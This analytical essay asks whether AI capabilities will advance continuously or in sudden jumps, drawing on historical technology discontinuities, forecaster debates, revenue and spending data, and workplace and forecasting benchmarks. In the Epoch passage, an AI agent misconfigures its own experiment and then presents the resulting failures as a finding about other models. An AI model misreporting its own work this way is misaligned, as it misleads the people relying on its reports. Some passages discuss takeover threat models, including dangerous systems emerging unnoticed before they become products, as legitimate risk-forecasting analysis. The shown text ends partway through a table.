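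Crossing trends would produce this pattern. A new technology can overtake an old one in this way only if it has been improving faster, and once it takes the record, the record improves at the new technology's rate. The *Great Eastern* was not part of a faster trend, and its record for ship length stood for four decades. The Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 meters about a century after Djoser, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. So whether fast progress continues after a jump seems to depend on what caused the jump.

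However, part of the coincidence comes from AI Impacts' method. When a trend becomes steeper, the researchers usually wait until the third point before they treat the faster rate as normal. They compare the first two points with the old, slower rate, so an acceleration without a real break can show up as one or two jumps. This doesn't explain away the flight or the missile, but it makes 14 out of 15 much weaker evidence.

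### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

To get a less biased sample, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He judged the discontinuity to be big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent), including aviation, printing, radar and aluminum production. Condoms, roller coasters and portable gas stoves were among the 18 that probably had none.

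Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia and his own judgment, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. He counted the transistor as a big discontinuity, in particular the type that made integrated circuits possible. But the number of calculations a dollar could buy rose at almost the same rate before and after that type was invented in 1959. He guessed that about a third of his 12 discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

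That is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32 percent, but the two figures measure different things. An AI Impacts researcher explained in a comment that the group had filtered its candidates twice before calculating anything, first by asking for suggestions and then by dropping the unpromising ones. Sempere had applied no such filter, but many of his entries are whole fields, such as robotics, which contain many separate trends and so have more chances to include a jump.

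Yearly rates are even less certain. If Sempere counts from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity is 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. If he leaves out printing and counts from no earlier than 1750, the average wait is 88 years, or about 1 percent a year. Both figures include only technologies that eventually had a big discontinuity.

### How far the cases apply to AI

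Two of AI Impacts' 38 trends are about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results, but those results covered only two years. This is too little evidence to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

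Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides large changes when a field is moving fast. A fourfold gain equals 70 years of progress if the measure had been growing by 2 percent a year, but only about three and a half years at 50 percent. In the discussion of Sempere's list, one commenter imagined a secret American AI project that cost $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate computing for AI was then growing, spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump, although people would surely have noticed it. The commenter thought such a project infeasible, which is a better reason to expect continuity than the small number of years.

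The survey also leaves out the first appearance of an ability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats measures that begin at zero separately, because any first success is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend at zero. That is reasonable for scooters or telegraphs, but many questions about AI concern whether a system can do something at all. Forecasters also usually want to know about a jump at a particular stage, such as when AI reaches human level, which is less likely than a jump at some point in the technology's history.

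Another commenter doubted that it was useful at all to ask whether progress was continuous, since with enough hindsight someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. This is a good objection to using a smooth graph as reassurance. It is a weaker objection to forecasting, because someone who had followed the right measure beforehand would have had a warning, as with rockets before 1957.

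So the base rates are weak evidence about AI, and the mechanisms are more useful. An AI system may write code much faster than a person and still save little time on a large project, because someone has to find and correct its mistakes. If a new version is reliable enough to finish the project alone, the time needed could fall from weeks to hours, even though speed and reliability had both been improving gradually. A forecaster can prepare for such a jump by tracking speed and reliability separately. Unlike the Atlantic, which has one width, projects differ in length and in how many mistakes are acceptable, so AI systems will become reliable enough for some kinds of work long before others.

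## Weak first versions and the investment they attract

On their record flight across the Atlantic, Alcock and Brown took the shortest practical route and crash-landed in Ireland. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts found many similarly poor first attempts while studying past technologies. If AI develops the same way, people will first see a new ability in a weak form, and investors will pay to improve it while others watch.

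### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa describes four patterns in major advances. First versions almost always have little practical use. They then improve very quickly. Lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation. Experts disagree about which methods will work until one of them succeeds.

The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa thinks first versions are weak in this way because inventors who want to reach a milestone improve the one property it depends on and neglect the rest. Theodore Maiman's competitors in the race to build a laser were working on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right. Few researchers in the race expected Maiman's winning design to work.

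From 1800 to 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser appeared in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, a gain of roughly a billion times. A first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and people learn more about a device once they can use it. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because it kept improving at a very steady rate through major changes in the underlying technology.

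Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the first pattern. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable bomb quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. A commenter objected that the physics alone explains the exception, since the Hiroshima bomb was a crude, inefficient prototype and still far exceeded every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but replied that lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over earlier lights, and the first one was still not very useful. Another attempt at a laser cost little, while the Hiroshima bomb used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium. If he is right, developers do more work before the first attempt when each attempt is expensive. He warns that a multibillion-dollar government project could produce an AI ability that is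 already a major danger in its first version.

Korzekwa has not checked the patterns rigorously, and he thinks there is a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his cases came to AI Impacts as candidates for sudden jumps, so his sample favors technologies with an identifiable first version. He accepts that an AI that changes the world may have no clear first version.

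### How promise attracts money

Christiano uses a similar observation to argue that powerful AI will not come as a complete surprise. He told Kosoy that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace and takes work to catch up. His examples include solar power, digital computers and early cars. In a small field, people may not notice the new approach until it is ahead, but in a large field they usually notice well before that and invest a significant fraction of what the older approach receives. This money funds improvements, which attract more investment. Outsiders can then follow both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old one.

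A group can still surprise everyone by working in private, but the larger the field, the less a secret project of a given size can get ahead of it. Christiano gives the example of a group that puts in 20 person-years before announcing anything. That equals half a year of work by a field of 40 people, but only a thousandth of a year of work by a field of 20,000.

In September 2021, Christiano debated this argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone and expects few signs beforehand. One of Yudkowsky's examples was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that the jump equalled only a few years of progress, and that it happened because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected that anyone who built a really powerful AI would instead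 be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

Investment makes a newcomer easier to see, but it also shortens the wait until it catches up. Suppose the newcomer performs at a fraction f of the older approach's level when the public first learns of it. Each year its performance is multiplied by G, and the older approach's by H. Then

warning in years = ln(1/f) / ln(G/H)

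If the older approach improves by 5 percent a year, this gives:

| Newcomer's level when it becomes public | Newcomer improves 20% a year | Newcomer doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth of the older approach | 17 years | 3.6 years |
| Half | 5 years | 1.1 years |
| Nine-tenths | 9 months | 2 months |

A new approach that starts at a tenth of the older approach's level and receives little investment would give the public 17 years' warning. If investment doubled its performance every year, the public would have less than four years' warning, or two months if its developers also kept it private until it had nearly caught up. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how soon the work becomes public as well as on how much investment it attracts.

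### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy accepts that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than what already exists, because turning an idea into a working system involves many small details. She thinks a new idea usually speeds up a field's progress without causing a discontinuity. But a forecaster who extends the old trend past the arrival of the new idea will still be wrong.

This matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. Kosoy thinks a fundamentally new AI technology is unlikely to appear in any particular year, but she would not be very surprised to see one within a decade. If the chance were 5 percent a year, a forecast that nothing new would appear would have a 95 percent chance of being right over one year, but only a 60 percent chance over ten. Christiano partly agreed. He thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, but probably not within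 five.

Kosoy also gives reasons why AI might become dangerous before it is a commercial product. Most software needs a user interface and has to work with other software before anyone will buy it, but a system acting against people's wishes might need neither. Turning a system into a profitable product also involves making it do what its owners want, so the uncontrolled version could come first. She acknowledges that making a system fast enough can also take a long time, and that people may still have time to react if the first very capable AI is extremely slow.

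She also objected that the argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any surprise, someone can say that the successful group was working in a small field. Another participant answered that progress is jumpy in narrow fields and smooth in broad ones, because the jumps in many narrow fields average out. Kosoy found this persuasive but asked how to do the averaging. The Manhattan Project changed the world, even though it might be only a small jump in an average over all military technology.

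This last point seems right to me only for technologies that can do great damage on their own. For most purposes the average is what matters, since a jump in one small field has little effect until other things catch up.

Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double in a single year before it had doubled over any four-year period, and a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would follow something like the more abrupt course Yudkowsky expects.

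### Would investors find the right approach?

Yudkowsky doubts that investors recognize the important approach in time. He argues that for Christiano to be right, everyone must know which approach leads to powerful AI, and many groups must already be spending heavily on it. Otherwise someone could spend $1 billion on that approach before anyone else had spent $100 million. He thinks important inventions often come from areas where few people were investing. The first airplane and the first nuclear reactor, for example, did not come from total spending on transport or total military research. Many companies were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but by his account no other team of about 15 people with similar computing power was trying to build anything like it. He thinks the decisive system could likewise be a strange prototype "off to one side" of a trillion dollars'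 worth of AI research.

Korzekwa's fourth pattern supports him here. If experts disagree about which method will work until somebody shows that one does, investors can hardly be sure where to put their money.

Yudkowsky also thinks a precursor can contain nearly all the necessary ideas and still have almost no effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Even a useful precursor may earn little, because regulators and institutions are slow to let people use it. In one of his scenarios, the company that builds the fatal AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

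Christiano answered that if a system can improve itself explosively in a day, one that could do so in a month should have existed years earlier. He also argued that if a world-ending system can appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky's answer about regulation is weaker for software, which companies can often sell without waiting for approval. Yudkowsky himself said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as an AI programming assistant.

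### Revenue from large models

In 2023 Christiano estimated that large, general deep learning systems would bring in about $1 billion that year, and perhaps much more. He thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, possibly sooner. He also thought existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further technical progress or new regulations.

Revenue grew much faster than Christiano had expected. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to figures from its stock-market filing reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Even without counting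 other developers, the two companies were together earning at a rate of about $108 billion a year, more than ten times what Christiano had expected by about then.

Christiano's forecast for programming assistants was also too low. In 2021 he called OpenAI's Codex, an early programming assistant, "still not useful" and guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. That comes to at most $320 million in 2026, or $80 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue from programming in the third quarter would be twice that if it made up only 1 percent of the company's total. But Codex started out weak, as Korzekwa's first pattern would suggest, and Christiano was right to expect rapid growth afterwards.

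Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year. If the earlier trend had been a doubling every year, that growth would have taken about 3.6 years, so the rise put revenue about 2.6 years ahead of trend. The rise was also spread over several quarters. Nolan's growth rates imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, between $1.4 billion the previous summer and $11.6 billion in the spring. This looks much more like acceleration than a discontinuity, although some of the growth may have come at competitors' expense.

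Christiano also worked out how much such figures should change people's minds. Suppose that someone who expects a sudden rise thinks AI could be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year just before it begins, with each tenfold step equally likely. The range has six steps. If revenue passes k of them without a sudden rise, that view has lost k/6 of its possibilities, while the gradual view always required revenue to pass through them. The odds should then shift toward the gradual view by a factor of

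1 / (1 − k/6)

At $1 billion, k is 2 and the factor is 1.5. At $100 billion, k is 4 and the factor is 3, so someone who began at even odds should now give the gradual view a 75 percent chance.

One critic rejected the starting assumption. He argued that believing in a sudden rise doesn't imply any particular forecast about today's AI products, just as the conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium. He added that anyone could have predicted revenue above $1 billion, because translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year and people were already using machines for the cheap end of it in the 1990s. If we accept only this second point, the range starts at $1 billion and has four steps. Revenue has passed two of them, so the factor falls from 3 to 2. The critic's first point could weaken the evidence further. He thought that present methods could become as important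 as the internet and then level off, with a different kind of AI causing the sudden rise. For someone already sure that revenue would reach a trillion dollars before leveling off, reaching $100 billion is no evidence.

Christiano replied that anyone who expects a sudden rise must at least predict that existing methods won't transform the world first. He asked what principle would allow those methods to earn $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. The challenge is fair, but revenue is still far too low to test it.

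### Spending on computing

Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue, since companies can put much of what their AI produces back into their own work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up what five companies plan to spend on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending |
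| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

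In 2021 Christiano estimated research and development spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he bet that the total would reach trillions. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The amounts spent since then are far closer to what Christiano expected, but they include purchases of chips and buildings, which are not research and development, so the bet has not strictly come true. Christiano had also predicted that companies would bid up the price of what they needed. Anthropic now says that computing power bought at short notice costs it significantly more than computing power bought under multi-year contracts.

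Much of this money is a bet on future growth. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Four of the five companies in the table spent more on capital investment that quarter than their operations brought in. If investors lose confidence, they can cut funding, which slows the progress that attracts further investment. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized sales were the same as two months earlier. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending.

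Spending on this scale makes a jump caused by a sudden surge in investment less likely. One rich company can increase spending in a small field a hundredfold by entering it, but nobody can quickly multiply $828 billion by a hundred. It also takes time to turn money into computing power. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

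The same budgets make Yudkowsky's strange prototype easier to pay for. A $1 billion project would take about 0.1 percent of what the five companies plan to spend this year, and outsiders would not notice it in the totals. Christiano's argument is about a newcomer's size relative to its field, but a company can now secretly give an obscure approach more money than all AI research received not many years ago.

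Christiano's forecast about money was much closer than Yudkowsky's, though he underestimated the speed. AI publicly earned large sums and attracted enormous investment without first causing a global catastrophe. But nearly all of that revenue comes from improving an approach that was already well known in 2021, so it can't show whether a different approach would spend years in public view before overtaking this one, which was Kosoy's longer-term question. Revenue also measures only what customers will pay for, and the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released, so sales figures would not reveal a system that became dangerous before it became a product.

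## What AI learns in the laboratory and what it learns in use

Customers pay AI developers, but they also expose failures in the models, and their work produces data that developers can train on. If developers need this information to make a model better at most tasks, AI can improve only as fast as people adopt each version. If they don't need it, a model could become much more capable inside the laboratory before anyone outside notices.

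### Research, development and deployment at an AI company

AI research produces new training methods. Most current models go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely.

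Development makes these methods work at full scale. Engineers have to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, build the tasks for reinforcement learning, and turn the finished model into a product. Some of this work is slow and done by hand. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, in which one engineer spends a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model.

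Researchers also learn from large training runs which of their ideas work well. They usually measure an improved algorithm by how much less computing power it needs to reach the same performance, and an earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models to measure what each contributed. These measurements, combined with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, explained a factor of less than 100. Most of the remaining gain depended on scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew as both received more computing power. When the researchers included this effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930.

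Suppose a new design needs half as much computing power as the old one in a small test, and its advantage doubles whenever computing power grows tenfold. After six such increases, it needs only 1/128 as much as the old one. A laboratory that ran only small tests would think the improvement minor. So feedback can be slow and expensive even for work that never leaves the laboratory. But this advantage grows steadily with scale, so it would produce a jump only if a developer went straight from small models to very large ones.

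Reed, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, attributes most efficiency gains to better data instead. The two accounts need not conflict, because the switch from LSTMs to transformers happened years ago and more recent gains may have a different source. On either account, developers needed large amounts of computing power or better data as well as clever ideas.

Developers learn what they have overlooked when people use their products. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing them. With GPT-5, the company began choosing a model for users automatically, and many more people began to use the thinking models. OpenAI also sends engineers to work with customers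 such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized pesticide advice.

Revenue from customers, along with investors' money, pays for the next round of research and development. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2026 spending was more than half of the company's revenue for that quarter.

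### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. In their account, a technology goes through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention roughly corresponds to research and innovation to development, while adoption and diffusion divide application into what individual users do and what whole organizations and societies do. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay, gives each stage its own examples, measures and speed limits:

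| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety takes time to establish |
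| Diffusion | Extreme personalization of software | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims that people often confuse. The first is that AI's effects on society will be gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly, because the slow steps are outside the technology. They would therefore expect gradual effects even from AI that improved its own design. The second is that the pace of adoption also limits innovation. Narayanan says that "Learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. Only the second claim bears on whether AI capabilities can jump. Someone could accept that hospitals and courts will take decades to reorganize around AI and still expect a very capable system to appear suddenly.

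The case for the second claim is that some failures show up only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, repeats the essay's example of a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers also can't easily get much of the knowledge they need for training. Companies keep some of it secret, and nobody has written down much of the rest, such as how a particular office handles an unusual request.

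Whether AI adoption is slow depends on how one measures it. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that the share of American employees who use AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, and that the internet took about five years to become as common. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while their opponents reply that signing up is a much smaller step than reorganizing a business.

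The skeptics' measure is better for economic growth. But developers don't need the whole economy to adopt a product to discover its failures. A few hundred law firms might reveal most of what goes wrong when AI does legal work, even if most lawyers never used it. So developers can get feedback quickly even while AI spreads slowly, if each field has some early users who are willing to share what they find.

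*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions will adopt AI slowly but disputes that AI must improve gradually. It predicts that AI agents get little from their own attempts until their ability to check results automatically passes a threshold, after which each improvement helps produce the next. The paper says that if agents' success rises smoothly as automatic checking improves, with no bend in the curve, its claim of a threshold fails and Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support.

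### Chess and driving

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned from results that could be checked automatically and without error. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from the most promising moves. The program played against itself, and after each game it adjusted the network according to who had won. Second Thoughts says AlphaZero needed three hours of training to become better than any human player in history.

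AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need 114 years to play a million. AlphaZero could play them quickly and many at a time, because a game played inside a computer is real chess and the rules alone determine who has won.

Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. A better car can drive in harder conditions, where it collects more useful data, which engineers use to improve it again. But the technology behind Waymo, the leading American operator, dates back about 20 years. The company had to test each stage on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone.

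When Second Thoughts made this comparison, Waymo did not yet carry the public on freeways. It began in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by February 2026 it reported giving more than 400,000 rides a week. But new failures have kept appearing as the service grows. Waymo cars once filled a parking lot while waiting for passengers and honked at one another through the night. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent Waymo's staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff were slow to reply, and the stopped cars added to the traffic jams. Engineers who tested one car at a time could easily have missed both problems.

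Simulation can replace a growing part of road testing. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes a driving program that learned entirely from 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, in traffic where every car was learning at the same time. One machine with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. The program never trained on human driving, but it did better than the previous best programs on recorded scenes from real roads. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, uses the same approach to generate millions of difficult merges, cut-ins and near misses.

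These results weaken the contrast with chess. Driving needed decades of road trials partly because earlier developers lacked good simulators, and a company that started today might need far fewer. But a recorded scene is easier to handle than a live road. Simulators can give a program a great deal of practice, but they contain only the kinds of situation that somebody thought to include or that the simulated drivers happen to create. Developers still need real roads to discover other situations, such as a citywide power cut that nobody thought to simulate.

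### Reed's case for deployment

Tom Reed thinks that most skills resemble driving more than chess, and that many are harder to simulate than driving. He argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce a system superhuman at everything, because AI gets good at what it can practice, and developers lack the data it would need to practice most things.

Programming is an exception because the internet contains huge amounts of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He points out that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public record of how founders persuade investors to fund a company. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the data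 to teach AI to program.

He also doubts that a laboratory could tell whether its models were improving. Software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test. Developers who optimize against a flawed test may get better scores without better work. Reed's essay takes its title from this problem, known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If this happens in programming, where tests are comparatively good, he expects the problem to be worse in politics or business.

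One of Reed's examples works against his argument. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. This shows that describing a task is different from doing it, but not that Claude has to be deployed to learn the game. Dominion has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a laboratory could train the model by having it play against itself, as DeepMind did for chess. Reed's argument is stronger for tasks whose outcome depends on what other people want.

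For those tasks he borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows in advance which products people will buy, because their preferences become known only through their choices. A simulator can't contain information that doesn't exist yet. A company could simulate customers from past sales, which should work for a small change to a familiar product but much less well for something unlike anything on the market.

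### Learning from fewer examples, and from other tasks

An obvious reply is that people need far fewer examples than AI does, so better learning methods could make up for scarce data. Reed answers that no improvement helps when the amount of relevant data is zero. A simple formula shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that

effective practice = s × (d + t × r)

where d is the number of examples of the task itself, r is the number of examples of related tasks, t is the fraction of a direct example that each related one is worth, and s is how efficiently the system learns. If d and t are both zero, raising s does nothing, as Reed says. But with ten million related examples each worth a thousandth of a direct one, the system has the equivalent of 10,000 direct examples, and learning ten times as efficiently raises that to 100,000. So the disagreement about learning efficiency is largely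 a disagreement about t, or how well skills transfer.

Second Thoughts mentions the possibility that an AI with superhuman programming skill would also have learned to plan, keep track of a long project and correct its own mistakes, and could then learn other work with little feedback. Reed finds no compelling evidence for this. He thinks that if reinforcement learning in one area broadly improved performance in others, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now and would not be paying engineers to fix failures one at a time. This is fair evidence that skills don't transfer completely, but it doesn't show that they barely transfer, because a company that wants a reliable product will pay to fix particular failures even if its models generalize fairly well.

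A commenter on Reed's essay added that generalization may not improve smoothly. In grokking, a neural network first memorizes its training examples and much later, sometimes abruptly, begins to solve new ones. If something similar happened with broad skills, more training could produce a jump in many areas at once. Researchers have mostly studied grokking in small networks on simple problems, so such a jump is a possibility to watch for rather than a forecast. The commenter also expected developers to get enough data from industries where deployment is easy, perhaps including online software.

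Another reply is that a system could learn on the job, as people do. If it could learn very quickly, it would not need to know everything when it left the laboratory. Reed asks how a laboratory could develop such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But a laboratory has games, programming languages and scientific datasets, and it can hold some back to test how fast a model learns something unfamiliar. These might not be varied enough, but they are a reasonable start.

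If AI systems could learn on the job, deployment would matter more and go much faster. At present, a customer may find a failure months before a new model corrects it. If thousands of copies of a system could learn from their mistakes and share the lessons, the same correction might take a day. Reed could therefore be wrong that deployment has to be slow, even if superhuman ability does require it.

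Reed accepts two ways around his argument. In programming, and in some marketing and legal work, AI companies can be their own customers. They could also recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras. He thinks that would take time and a lot of money, though the companies have much more money than they did a few years ago.

### Tests on real work

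If Reed is right, models should do best at work with clear feedback and lag at work that depends on judgment. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's jobs. In an earlier trial, reported in *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents a selection of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

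*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger test that followed, which included programming, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined tasks such as programming than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for some of the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models, although its own setup had caused them.

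Hong (2026) reports in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that in the next round, three weeks later, none of the six models reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Reed's argument predicts this last failure in particular. A model can't give itself useful feedback, however many attempts it makes, if it doesn't recognize better work.

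However, if Epoch used the same tasks and standards in both rounds, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's stayed the same. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Anthropic probably didn't train its models on Epoch's own office work, so these gains suggest that skills learned elsewhere transfer to it. The gains could also come from training on similar work for other customers, and Epoch's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

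AI agents can also complete only a small share of freelance work, but that share is growing fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete paid projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, well enough for a client to accept. The best agent managed 2.5 percent when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Long office projects are harder still. On projects that would take a person weeks and involve thousands of messages, transcripts and data files, the same model met every requirement only 3 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Developers have since released stronger models.

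So far, the evidence fits a moderate version of Reed's argument. AI lags at work that is hard to grade, but it is improving quickly at that work even though it has not yet spread through the whole economy.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that much of what happens is unpredictable, and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. More computing power helps a lot in chess, where it lets a program look further ahead, but they thought it would help much less in predicting an election.

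Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals were well ahead, by 20 points per question, and four quarters of results showed no clear sign that the bots were catching up. By spring 2026, when 173 bots entered Metaculus's tournament, the gap had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead from May to August at 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

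The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a round in which people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) covers the companies behind such systems. A round has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly concludes that AI models probably now match superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on a different test. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do now.

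A tie is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do much better than people. But AI closed a large gap in about a year, and the results don't show that it will stop at the human level. If human forecasters are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should level off close to the professionals over the next few rounds. The prediction will have failed if the bots pull clearly ahead instead. Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that people can use AI to improve their own forecasts. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that is allowed to use the best bot can always copy its answers.

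Forecasting is also a problem for the strong form of Reed's argument. The events being forecast depend on the choices of millions of people, which no simulator can reproduce, but developers can still train a model to forecast without having customers. They can train it on past questions, as long as it hasn't already seen the answers, and then score its predictions on new questions once the outcomes are reported. This requires information from the outside world, but that information is public and free.

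### Where fast feedback is available

The pace at which AI can learn a task therefore depends on who or what can judge an attempt, and how soon.

| What judges the attempt | Examples | What sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules or a complete test | Chess, formal proofs, making a program run faster | Computing power |
| A large experiment on the developer's own computers | New training methods | Computing power and the length of each run |
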